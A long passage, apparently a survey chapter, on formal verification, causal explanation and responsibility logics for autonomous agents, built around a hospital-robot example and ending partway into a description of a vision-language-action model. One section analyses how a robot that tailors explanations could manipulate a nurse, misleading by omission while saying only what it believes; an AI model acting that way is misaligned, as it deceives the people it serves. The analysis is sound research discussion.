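A trace records what one robot did while it was running. An investigator can learn from it why the hospital robot took the back corridor on a particular night, but not whether the same program might some day take that corridor for no good reason. The trace also doesn't show why a dispatcher sent the message that changed the robot's plans. Logics of intention can help with both questions, but people usually apply them from outside the program, because most agent programs don't run them.

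### How programs and logics fit together

A Gwendolen program matches plans to events and works through a stack of steps. It does not reason about possible timelines or check whether its goals are persistent in Cohen and Levesque's sense. Rao and Georgeff (1995) observed that formal theories of agents and working implementations had developed in parallel with little or no connection. According to *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, this gap had prevented people from using logics of belief and goals to verify agent programs. The paper presents GOAL, a programming language with a matching logic. The connection was still incomplete in 2017, when *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, called for closer links between research on intention and work on planning, actions and belief revision.

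Dennis and colleagues connect the two more loosely. They borrow the logicians' vocabulary but define each term by what is stored in the program.

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| BEL p | The program's interpreter can derive p from its beliefs |
| GOAL p | p is one of the program's goals |
| INTEND p | p is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan that can achieve p |
| ACTION a | a was the last action to change the environment, and this agent performed it |

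An engineer can look up all of these in a running robot, but not the trees in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The robot also believes only what its own interpreter would derive, not everything that follows from its beliefs. But these definitions are very weak. If the robot selected a plan for the delivery and dropped it a second later for no reason, it would still count as having intended the delivery.

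The older logics can supply the missing requirements as specifications. For example, an engineer could use Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy to test whether the program ever abandons the delivery while still believing it possible and unfinished. The program could follow this rule without containing it.

### Checking every run

Model checking is an automatic way to carry out such a test. The engineer writes down a property, and the checker explores every reachable state of the program, looking for a run that breaks it. For the hospital robot, one property might be:

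```
always( ACTION drive(back) → BEL blocked(main) )
```

An engineer might want to establish that the robot never takes the back corridor unless it believes the main one is blocked. Even if this held in a thousand traces, the robot could still break the rule the next night. A completed formal check rules out exceptions for all the inputs the engineer allowed for.

Many model checkers work on a simplified description of a system, so people have to trust that the description matches the code. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by using AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself on a modified Java virtual machine. The virtual machine marks each point where the run could have gone differently, and later returns to try the alternatives.

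The check still needs something to represent the robot's surroundings, so the engineers list the beliefs that could come from sensors and the messages that could come from other agents. Each time the program acts, the checker tries every combination, including unlikely ones. In a check of a cruise-control program, for instance, the driver could be braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor might report this.

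### Satellites in a line

One of their published cases involves a group of satellites that have to form a line. A leader assigns the positions, and each follower reports when it is holding its own. The leader can't see the followers, so it depends on these reports. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked that a follower assigned to the middle never sends a report it doesn't believe:

```
always( ACTION send(leader, maintaining) →
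        BEL my_position(middle) ∧ BEL maintaining(middle) )
```

The checker could supply or withhold the information that the follower was close to the middle, a plan for getting there, and orders to form or abandon the line. The check did not include thruster failures. The search covered 472 states and took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a laptop, and the property held.

This amounts to a proof that the satellite's reports are sincere. A hospital might want a similar proof about its robot's explanations, for example that the robot never tells a nurse the main corridor is blocked unless it believes it is.

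The satellite program also shows that model checking can find faults that ordinary tests miss. Its developers had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical test models. Model checking then found two cases they had missed. In one, a satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it detected that another thruster had broken. In the other, a satellite received a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. The developers added plans to handle both. If these events never happened in that order during the earlier tests, the test records couldn't have revealed the faults.

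### A proof about decisions

None of these results guarantees that a satellite is where it believes it is. Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove claims about what the agent believes, rather than the claim that nothing bad ever happens. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the physical world, which would contain assumptions that users might never notice.

Dennis and colleagues prefer to state the assumptions separately. In another example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for someone buried in rubble. The checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This doesn't mean that it will find anyone. They then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still, and an automatic prover showed that, under these assumptions, the robot finds the person.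 The proof fails if the person can crawl to another square.

For the hospital robot, the corresponding assumption would be that the corridor is blocked whenever the robot believes it is. The property about the robot's decisions still held even if the camera software was wrong about the obstacle.

A program can also satisfy a property for a bad reason. Suppose the hospital demanded proof that the robot never takes a route it believes will wake a patient. A program that never forms beliefs about patients would pass, so the engineer would also have to check that the program forms this belief whenever it receives the relevant information.

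Proofs about ethical choices also depend on the information the agent is given. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, an agent that receives several plans from a planner, each marked with the ethical principles it affects. Ethan ranks the plans using a policy written for the situation. Model checking showed that it selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other option is worse. But if the planner failed to mark the back-corridor plan as disturbing patients, Ethan could choose it and the proof would still be correct. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on this work and proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

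### What checking costs

The number of states grows quickly as engineers allow for more events. Dennis and colleagues report these figures for a single satellite:

| Failures allowed for | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The comparison is rough because the properties differ. The property in the middle row was stronger than the one in the last row. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the stronger property to all three thrusters, the search became too large to finish in a reasonable time.

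Road vehicles are even harder to verify. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked a program that lets a vehicle join a convoy. They proved that the program never starts the lane change unless it believes the convoy's leader has agreed. Verifying the program for one vehicle took around 12 hours, and checking a whole convoy this way was infeasible. The model checker, AJPF, also couldn't handle timing, such as how long a vehicle takes to join.

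They split the problem, using AJPF to check each vehicle's decisions and a second checker, Uppaal, to check the timing of the whole convoy. For Uppaal, they reduced each agent program to its inputs and outputs. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify properties of a convoy with a leader and three followers. One such property was that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure does so within 50 to 90 seconds. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, later added the space each vehicle needs.

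Splitting the problem saves time, but it relies on hand-written models, which AJPF was meant to avoid. A mistake in the Uppaal models that Kamali and colleagues wrote could make the timing results wrong. To reduce this risk, they checked that the agent program behaved as the models described.

A more worrying problem is that engineers may have to remove parts of the program before they can verify it. Kamali and colleagues left out the procedures for keeping the convoy safe when messages arrive late and for dissolving it when the delay is too long. With these included, AJPF couldn't verify any property. A hospital shouldn't accept a proof about a robot's routine decisions as evidence of how it will handle emergencies if its engineers left the emergency procedures out of the verified program.

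Noisy sensors cause a different difficulty. The checker tries every possible input, so the proof about decisions holds for any sensor error that the engineers included. But the checker treats rare and common errors alike, so it can't be used to work out how often a hospital robot will take a needless detour. Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove probabilistic statements, for example that if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent will not believe it is in a bad state. They had begun to connect AJPF to a probabilistic checker.

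Researchers are still working on the tools. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), for example, concerns a specification language based on GOAL. Model checking happens before deployment, so even a 12-hour search doesn't slow the robot down, but the engineers have to repeat it when they change the program.

### Asking about something that never happened

People sometimes ask about a single case that isn't in the record. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. An inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The rover has never tried to go there, so the record contains no trace of an attempt.

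In the design that Luckcuck and colleagues proposed, the explainer sends the instruction to the agent program as a dry run. The program tries to select a plan and reports what prevented it. The rover can then reply that, according to its map, the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. They had not yet built the design, but they expected that agent programs would probably need modifying to support dry runs.

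A dry run takes much less work than model checking, and an inspector can understand the answer without reading a formula. However, a dry run tests only one instruction in one set of circumstances, and a rover that refuses an instruction might accept it with a different map. Luckcuck and colleagues would use both methods, and suggest translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people can check them against what the system is supposed to do.

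### Tracing an act to its root cause

A trace can link the robot's action to the message that prompted it, but it does not include the sender's reasons. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) offers a way to continue the search for reasons through other agents. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the result of performing a sequence of actions from some starting point. The modeller writes down when each action is possible and, for each fact that can change, exactly which actions change it.

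Khan's definition of a cause works backwards from an outcome. The direct cause is the action that made the outcome true, provided it stayed true afterwards. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the direct cause possible or gave it the conditions it needed to have its effect. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) had already extended this kind of analysis to changes in what an agent knows, and Khan adds changes in what it intends. The definition of an explanation is roughly:

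```
a explains p  if  a is a cause of p,
              or  some action b explains p,
                  the agent that did b did it because it intended q,
                  and a caused that agent to intend q
```

The definition is recursive, so the explanation can go from one agent's action to another agent's request, and then to what made the second agent want to send it.

In Khan's example of rescue drones, Drone 1 has to reach a destination through either location A or location B, and it prefers to visit A on the way. The controller knows there is a storm at A, but the drone doesn't.

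| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Drone 1 takes off |
| 1 | The controller tells drone 1 about the storm at A |
| 2 | The controller asks drone 1 to visit B |
| 3 | The controller tells drone 2 about the storm |
| 4 | The controller sends drone 2 a request as well |
| 5 | Drone 1 flies to B |
| 6 | Drone 1 flies on to the destination |

Someone asks why drone 1 visited B. The direct cause is its flight at time 5, which is correct but unhelpful. Taking off is an indirect cause, because the drone couldn't have flown to B from the ground. Khan uses a separate program to infer the intention behind the flight, which was to visit B, and then identifies the controller's request at time 2 as the cause of that intention. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, present the same example and call the request the intention's only cause. The same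 history includes messages to drone 2, but they are not part of the explanation.

However, the definitions seem to favour the warning at time 1 as the cause of drone 1's intention to visit B. In this logic, an agent intends whatever happens in all the futures that fit its chosen goals. Once the drone knows about the storm, it can't fly to A, so every future in which it reaches its destination includes a visit to B. It therefore intends to visit B from the moment of the warning, before the controller asks it to, and the request can't have caused an intention that already existed.

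This is a form of the side-effect problem, since the visit to B counts as intended only because it has become unavoidable. If there were a third route to the destination, the warning alone wouldn't have committed the drone to B, and the published answer would be right. The difference could matter in an investigation. Suppose a dispatcher tells the hospital robot that the main corridor is shut and then asks it to use the back one. The investigator should ask why the dispatcher chose that route if the request is the root cause, but should first check whether the corridor was really shut if the root cause is the warning.

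The account also depends on the program that infers intentions, which Khan treats as a black box. If the program infers the wrong intention, the logic will find the causes of one the drone never had. For a robot with an agent program, an obvious improvement would be to take the intention from the trace, but that wouldn't help with a human dispatcher, whose intentions nobody recorded.

Rostamigiv and Khan acknowledge other limits. The order of events must be known, everyone must be able to observe every action, and each action's outcome must be certain. The last condition is hard to meet for a robot whose wheels may or may not wake someone. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) describes a version that drops this condition and distinguishes actions that certainly caused an outcome from those that possibly did. Somebody still has to write the rules for every action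 and fact, and an explanation can't include a cause that the modeller left out.

### A robot that keeps to its intentions

An explanation based on an intention is more useful if the robot reliably acts on its intentions. When the hospital robot says it is delivering medicine, the nurse will assume that it won't wander off or wait an hour before starting. In *What do you really want to do?*, Gomez, Sridharan and Riley build these expectations into the robot. Their theory of intentions requires it to persist with a goal and not to procrastinate. Robots don't usually run theories of intention, but this one reasons with these principles while it acts. The theory is a logic program and doesn't use Cohen and Levesque's possible timelines.

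In one example, a robot that can hold one book at a time has to move two books from an office to a library, so it plans two trips. After the first, it observes that the second book is already in the library. If it simply followed its plan, it would return to the office for a book that wasn't there. It could avoid this by reconsidering the plan after every observation, but in a complex building that would take too much computation. The theory of intentions lets the robot pick out the observations relevant to its current action and goal. When it observes the second book, it infers that the rest of the plan is unnecessary and stops.

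The robot reasons at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, it uses logic to plan steps such as moving a book to the library. It can use rules with exceptions, for instance that books are usually in the library but cookbooks may be in the kitchen. For each step, it then uses the relevant part of a more detailed description to plan the individual movements. It uses probabilities only when carrying out these movements, since sensor readings may give no more than 95% certainty that a book is on the table. This partly answers the complaint that logics of intention do not account for noisy sensors.

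Gomez and colleagues tried the system on a simulated office assistant, a Baxter robot moving objects on a table, and a wheeled Turtlebot making deliveries. Gomez (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports that the system was more reliable and computationally efficient than two alternatives, one without the theory of intentions and one without the zooming. These results are good reasons to use it, but they don't show that people found the robot easier to follow. Stopping halfway through a job may look odd to someone who hasn't noticed the second book, so the robot would still have to explain why it stopped.

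### Choosing what to tell someone

A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes, which the robot's record of its own decisions may not contain. Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, sets out a research programme for machines that take this into account. Such a machine would plan what to say using an explicit goal and a model of the listener's beliefs, wishes and emotions.

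Lorini's example is Rob, a conversational agent whose goal is to get Ann to stop driving to work. If Rob believes that Ann cares mainly about money, it tells her that cycling is cheaper. The hospital robot could plan an explanation in the same way, with the nurse's understanding as its goal. Lorini reports that a fairly simple logic is enough for one machine talking to one person. Reasoning in this logic is NP-complete, but standard solvers often handle such problems well. Planning what to say is harder, but these solvers can still be used for it.

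The main weakness is the model of the listener, because people rarely say what they believe, and their biases and personalities are hard to write down as rules. Lorini therefore wants machines to learn part of the model. For example, Rob might infer from Ann's past choices that she prefers cycling unless it's raining or too hot. The remaining challenges are to combine this kind of planning with explanation and with legal and moral norms.

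Lorini argues that machine learning can't provide these abilities without logic. Logic is useful even if this strong claim is wrong. If designers write the robot's goal in a formal language, an investigator can read what the robot was trying to achieve by speaking, and a solver can test whether a planned message breaks a rule.

The rules need careful design, because a machine that can tailor an explanation can also manipulate people. Lorini notes that an agent could bypass someone's reasoning by provoking fear, and suggests, as an example of a norm, forbidding the machine to make someone believe something it believes is false. A hospital robot meant to keep the nurse calm could obey this rule and still mislead. It could say that the main corridor was blocked, which it believed, and leave out that it expected to wake a patient.

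## Can a logic say how much blame an agent bears?

If the hospital robot expected to wake a patient, how much blame it bears depends on whether it was trying to wake someone and on what else it could have done. Researchers have tried to make such judgments exact in two ways. Stit logic sorts an agent's part in a harm into categories, while causal models yield a degree of blame between 0 and 1. The two approaches lead to different judgments about the same robot.

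### Choices as branches in time

"Stit" is short for "sees to it that". Stit logic uses branching time, as Rao and Georgeff's logic does. An agent's choice rules out some of the branches, and chance and other agents settle which of the rest comes about. The agent sees to it that something happens if it happens on every branch its choice leaves open. Three of the timelines from the blocked corridor make a small tree:

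```
02:00 ─┬─ take the back corridor ─┬─ B: a patient wakes, the medicine arrives
       │                          └─ C: a patient wakes, a locked door stops the robot
       └─ wait by the obstacle ────── D: nobody wakes, the medicine never arrives
```

If the robot takes the back corridor, it sees to it that a patient wakes, because a patient wakes in both B and C. It doesn't see to it that the medicine arrives, even if B happens, because the door might have been locked.

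Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, uses this idea to define three categories of responsibility that the logician Jan Broersen had distinguished. An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, *informationally* responsible if it did so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it did so knowingly and on purpose. The logic has these operators, renamed here for readability:

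| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CAN p | p is true on at least one branch from this moment |
| STIT p | p is true on every branch the agent's choice leaves open |
| KNOW p | p is true in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the actual one |
| INTEND p | p is true throughout at least one of the agent's intentions, each of which is a set of possible situations |
| OUGHT p | every action that is best, given the facts, results in p |
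| OUGHT-S p | every action that is best, given what the agent knows, results in p |

Each category has an active form, for bringing something about, and a passive form, for failing to prevent it.

| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | STIT p ∧ CAN STIT ¬p | p ∧ CAN STIT ¬p |
| Informational | KNOW STIT p ∧ CAN KNOW STIT ¬p | p ∧ KNOW ¬STIT ¬p ∧ CAN KNOW STIT ¬p |
| Motivational | KNOW STIT p ∧ INTEND STIT p ∧ CAN KNOW STIT ¬p | p ∧ KNOW ¬STIT ¬p ∧ INTEND ¬STIT ¬p ∧ CAN KNOW STIT ¬p |

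All six formulas require that the agent could have prevented the outcome, and the lower four also require that it could have done so knowingly. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, show why knowledge matters. A truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction. A car driver can avoid it either by slowing down or by speeding up, but doesn't know the truck's speed and so can't tell which will work. If the driver guesses wrong, Naumov and Tao do not count them as blamable for the crash. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio would be blamable for the same crash.

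The hospital robot is causally responsible for waking someone, since it could have waited. It is also informationally responsible if it knew that taking the back corridor would wake someone and that waiting would not. Logical omniscience is a problem here too, because the robot may count as knowing about the noise even if its program never worked it out.

### A foreseen consequence comes out as intended

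Whether the robot woke the patient on purpose depends on the truth condition for INTEND. Each intention is a set of situations compatible with what the agent knew before it chose, and any two intentions must overlap so that they are consistent with each other. The agent intends whatever is true in every situation in at least one of these sets.

It follows that the agent intends anything it knows will happen whatever it does, such as the sun rising. This isn't a problem for the theory of responsibility, because the agent couldn't have prevented the sunrise.

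A consequence that the agent could have avoided is a harder case. Suppose the robot intends the medicine to arrive. The medicine arrives in only one of the three timelines, B, so B is the only situation in that intention. In B the robot also sees to it that a patient wakes, so it intends that too. It knew this would happen and could knowingly have prevented it by waiting, so by these formulas it is motivationally responsible, meaning that it woke the patient on purpose. Because of the door, it isn't actively responsible for the delivery in any category. These two verdicts are nearly the opposite of what an investigator would want.

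The result is stranger if the robot could also have delivered the medicine by a quiet route, without waking anyone. Its intention could then include that quiet delivery as well as B. No patient wakes in the quiet delivery, so the robot need not have intended the waking, even if it ignored the quiet route and knowingly drove past the wards. It could therefore be judged less blameworthy than a robot that had no quiet route. Rao and Georgeff avoided this problem by letting an agent's intentions include futures it doesn't believe possible, but in Ramírez Abarca's logic, intentions contain only situations the agent can't rule out.

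### Obligations

Being responsible for something isn't bad in itself, so the logic also ranks possible futures by how good they are. Suppose staff have moved a patient into a normally empty room without telling the robot. The robot may then have an objective obligation to avoid that room, but not a subjective one.

Ramírez Abarca treats blame as greatest when an agent fails to do what it both objectively and subjectively ought to do. Blame is lower when the agent fails to do what it only subjectively ought to do, and lower still when it fails to do what it only objectively ought to do. Within each level, blame rises from causal to informational to motivational responsibility.

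These rankings are sensible, but the rule for finding the best action isn't much help to an investigator. One action beats another only if its outcomes are at least as good on every branch, whatever other agents do. Suppose delivering but waking someone (B) is better than waiting all night (D), which is better than waking someone and failing to deliver (C). Taking the back corridor could turn out better or worse than waiting, so neither action beats the other. The robot then has no obligation to keep quiet or to deliver, and gets neither blame nor praise.

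If the door is certain to be open, taking the back corridor is the only best action. Every best action then wakes a patient, so the robot *ought* to wake one and earns the highest degree of praise for doing so.

An earlier version of the system, in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022), handles the uncertain door better. It includes a third kind of "ought", which depends on expected value, so the possibility that the door is locked counts for less when it is unlikely.

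### Blame as a number

Probabilities are central to the other tradition. A causal model is a set of variables linked by equations, such as one that makes the noise on the ward depend on the robot's route and speed. By changing the value of a variable, one can work out what would have happened. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) represent an agent's outlook by probabilities and a utility function. Each combination of causal model and background conditions that the agent considers possible has a probability, and the utility function scores how good each outcome is.

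They compare the action *a* that the agent took with each alternative *b*. For a bad outcome p:

```
difference(a, b) = max( 0, P(p if a) − P(p if b) )

blame(a, b)      = difference(a, b) × ( N − max(cost(b) − cost(a), 0) ) / N

blame(a)         = the largest blame(a, b) for any alternative b
```

The cost of an action can include time, effort, distress and danger. If someone could have saved a stranger only by dying, and didn't, their choice made a large difference to whether the stranger lived, but we don't usually blame them. The number N, which is larger than any of the costs, sets how much they count. The larger N is, the less a high-cost alternative excuses the agent.

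This calculation for the hospital robot uses invented numbers. Driving past the wards at full speed has an 80% chance of waking someone, and N is 100. The robot could instead have driven slowly or waited for the porters to clear the main corridor. The cost of either alternative is the delay to the medicine.

| Alternative | Chance of waking someone | Extra cost | Difference | Cost factor | Blame |
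|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past slowly | 40% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Wait for the porters | 10% | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The robot's degree of blame is the larger figure, 0.36. Waiting would have prevented more harm, but the long delay excuses the robot from most of the blame for not waiting. If the medicine had not been urgent, the extra costs might have been only 2 and 10. The two figures would then be 0.39 and 0.63, so the robot's degree of blame would rise to 0.63.

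The choice of N matters almost as much. With the original costs and an N of 1,000, the robot's blame is 0.66. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and admit that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective. The blame value is therefore more useful for comparing choices under the same assumptions than as a measurement.

### Would the robot have gone anyway?

The degree of blame does not depend on intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if fixing that outcome in advance would have removed its reason to act. More exactly, the outcomes it intends to affect form the smallest set that, once fixed, would make some alternative at least as good as what the agent did. The agent intends the result it values most among those it thought possible.

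Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery earns 10 points, waking a patient loses 3 and making the trip loses 1. Taking the back corridor scores 6, and staying put scores 0. If the medicine were certain to arrive anyway, staying would score 10 and the robot would have no reason to go, so it intends the delivery. If a patient were certain to wake anyway, staying would score −3, and the robot would still do better by going. Making both outcomes certain would also make staying better, but making the delivery certain is enough by itself, so the robot doesn't intend the waking, however sure it is that someone will wake.

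Cohen and Levesque's logic can yield this verdict only with the message at five past two. But this definition has its own weakness, because its answer depends on how the modeller divides the world into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, but intends the death too if the modeller uses one variable for both. Likewise, if an engineer used one variable for "the robot gets past the wards and wakes someone", the robot would count as intending to wake someone.

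Another fault, identified by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, is that an agent can count as intending an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence. Under their revised test, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, since he wouldn't start the fire if he could get it some other way. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Like Bob, the hospital robot foresees an outcome that it doesn't intend.

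### Why the verdicts differ

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the robot's intention because only the causal model allows a certain counterfactual test. An investigator can suppose that the medicine would arrive even if the robot stayed put, and ask whether the robot would still have gone. The stit tree has no branch for that case. In every future where the medicine arrives, a patient also wakes, so the tree gives no way to distinguish the aim from the side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner criticise stit logic for lacking counterfactuals of this kind.

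The stit verdict isn't simply a mistake, though. Ward and colleagues distinguish *direct intent* in law, which covers only what someone wanted to bring about, from *indirect intent*, which also covers almost certain side effects. A robot that knew of no quiet way to deliver the medicine had something like an indirect intent to wake the patient. But that verdict no longer holds in stit logic once a quiet route is available, so the logic doesn't capture indirect intent properly either.

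Stit logic and the causal model also treat chance differently. With the percentages in the blame calculation, driving past at full speed leaves a 20% chance that everyone sleeps on, so the robot doesn't see to it that anyone wakes. Waiting leaves a 10% chance that someone wakes, so the robot couldn't have guaranteed a quiet night. In stit logic it therefore bears no responsibility in any category, active or passive, while in the causal model its blame is 0.36. Few outcomes are guaranteed for a machine with imperfect sensors and motors, so the causal model's answer is much more useful.

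But the causal measure gives an odd result when the harm would certainly have happened anyway. If a cleaning machine was going to wake the same patient at five past two, and the robot was sure of this, the robot's blame is zero because taking the back corridor made no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result even for a poisoner whose victim was certain to die by other means. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that the poisoner still caused and intended the death. They think a judgment of moral responsibility needs all three ingredients, but they give no formula for combining them.

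### The robot's blame or the designer's?

Read literally, these definitions measure the robot's blame using the robot's own probabilities. A typical agent program has true-or-false beliefs and an ordered list of plans, so somebody would first have to supply the probabilities and utilities. A worse problem is that a manufacturer could reduce its robot's blame by giving it less information. If the hospital robot's program contains no beliefs about patients, then by the robot's own probabilities every route is equally likely to wake someone, and its blame is zero.

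Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate this difficulty for people, such as a drunk driver who honestly believes that driving is safe or a lazy doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug. In such cases they would judge blame by the probabilities that the driver or doctor *should* have had. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) point out in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that the definition accepts any set of beliefs. Whoever applies it therefore has to state whose beliefs they are using.

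What a robot "should have known" is a question about the people who decided what it would know. But adding a designer's knowledge to the calculation isn't enough, because the calculation still uses the robot's options. The designer chose whether to include a rule about noise, not which of two corridors to take at two in the morning. Suppose this rule would have cut the chance of waking someone from 80% to 20%, at a cost of 5 with N at 100. The designer's blame is then 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, even if the robot's own blame is zero. The same method works for a dispatcher, whose options were to approve or refuse the route.

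Many philosophers would say that only the designer's and dispatcher's figures could measure blame. If blaming someone means fittingly resenting them, as Baum and colleagues hold, a number calculated from a robot's settings doesn't make resentment fitting. Some researchers who write these formalisms are similarly cautious. Jiang and Naumov (2025) say in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should for now probably pass to the agents' owners and manufacturers.

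People do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which participants assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. The experiment measured people's reactions and doesn't show that the robot deserved the blame.

The literal reading is still useful before anything goes wrong. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) proposes that an agent should anticipate its own responsibility and that of others, so it can avoid exposing anyone to blame. For the hospital robot, this could mean scoring each route and taking a less blameworthy one. After an incident, the robot's intentions may also be evidence about its makers. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally rather than negligently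 or by accident. Under that rule, the hospital robot's manufacturer would have good reason to prefer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to Ramírez Abarca's.

### Many hands

Usually no single designer is responsible for everything a robot does. One team may have written the camera software and another the route planner, while a ward manager approved the night schedule. Each may correctly believe that fixing their own part alone would not have kept the ward quiet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then gives each of them a degree of blame close to zero.

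Friedenberg and Halpern describe the same problem with 100 fishermen, who will wipe out the fish in a lake if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and does so too. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the group, which is higher the more easily its members could have coordinated to prevent the harm. They divide this blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to the blame of every group they could belong to. They show that it is the only method that shares out all the blame, ignores people's names, and never lowers the share of someone whose contribution to every group goes up.

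In their example, five of a committee's seven members vote against a bill that everyone wants to pass, and it fails. Calculated from the beliefs and costs of a member for whom switching sides would have had a high cost, the whole committee's blame is about 0.39 and that member's share is about 0.07. For a member who could have switched at a lower cost, the share is about 0.12. A robotics company could use the same method to distinguish a team that could easily have raised the noise problem from one that would have had to delay the launch.

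Shapley values can also divide responsibility between machines. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. The first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

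The first car has the larger share of responsibility because it was better able to stop. By the same formula, a car with no working brakes would bear none, because the formula describes what each car could have done at the time. Whoever sent that car out would still be a natural person to blame, which is why it matters that Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

Where the parties have agreed their duties in advance, a record of what each one attempted may be enough to assign blame. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, give the example of two factory robots that must lift packages together. If one tries to lift and the other doesn't, even on a second attempt, the record shows which robot broke the agreement, without anyone having to work out what either robot believed or intended.

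### Responsibility voids

Sometimes a group's procedure leaves nobody individually responsible, even though everyone involved is a competent adult. In formal work, this is called a responsibility void or a responsibility gap, though Matthias uses the second term differently. Jiang and Naumov take an example from American states where a prisoner avoids execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If both oppose clemency, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

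A hospital could easily create a void like this. Suppose the robot stays off the wards at night only if both the ward manager and the robot's operator tick a box, and neither does. Each can say that their tick would have changed nothing. On some versions of stit logic, both are responsible, because each one's choice guaranteed that the robot could enter. Under Ramírez Abarca's formulas, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed that the robot stayed out.

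If one tick is enough to keep the robot out, both people could have prevented the disturbance, and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when two agents make a decision, the only way to avoid this overlap is to let one of them decide alone. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they prove that a procedure has no void if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which some individual could have secured either outcome. In one example, a dean can make a decision or pass it to a committee that votes in secret. The dean is always individually responsible for the result, but no committee member is.

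Taking turns doesn't always prevent a void. If the ward manager goes first and leaves the box empty, the operator's tick can't keep the robot out. But *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows that when people act in turn, such voids disappear if people can also be responsible for the void itself, and for any void at that higher level. Here the ward manager is responsible for the void, because a tick would have left the operator responsible for the decision.

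The simplest remedy is to give one person the final say over night routes, but that person also needs to know enough to use it. Naumov and Tao assume in their proof that everyone can see what has happened so far. They give the example of someone drawing straws, who could have picked the other straw but could not have known which was short. A manager who has the authority to keep the robot off the wards but doesn't know who is asleep there is in much the same position.

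## What happens when the controller is learned?

The explanations and blame calculations for the hospital robot's detour all start from something a person wrote down, such as a plan, a goal or a score for each outcome. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training and contains no written plan, goal or score. If the robot had one, an investigator would find billions of numbers that together produced the turn into the back corridor, but none with a label such as "deliver the medicine" or "the main corridor is blocked".

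### Inside a vision-language-action model

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, and training it further on demonstrations of robot tasks. One example is DeepThinkVLA, which has 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe how it controls a robot arm:

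1. An image encoder turns the camera picture into a form that the language model can process together with the instruction.
2. The language model writes a short passage that names the objects in the scene and the next movement to make.
3. Using the picture, the instruction and the passage, the model produces a batch of ten movement commands, each made up of seven numbers.
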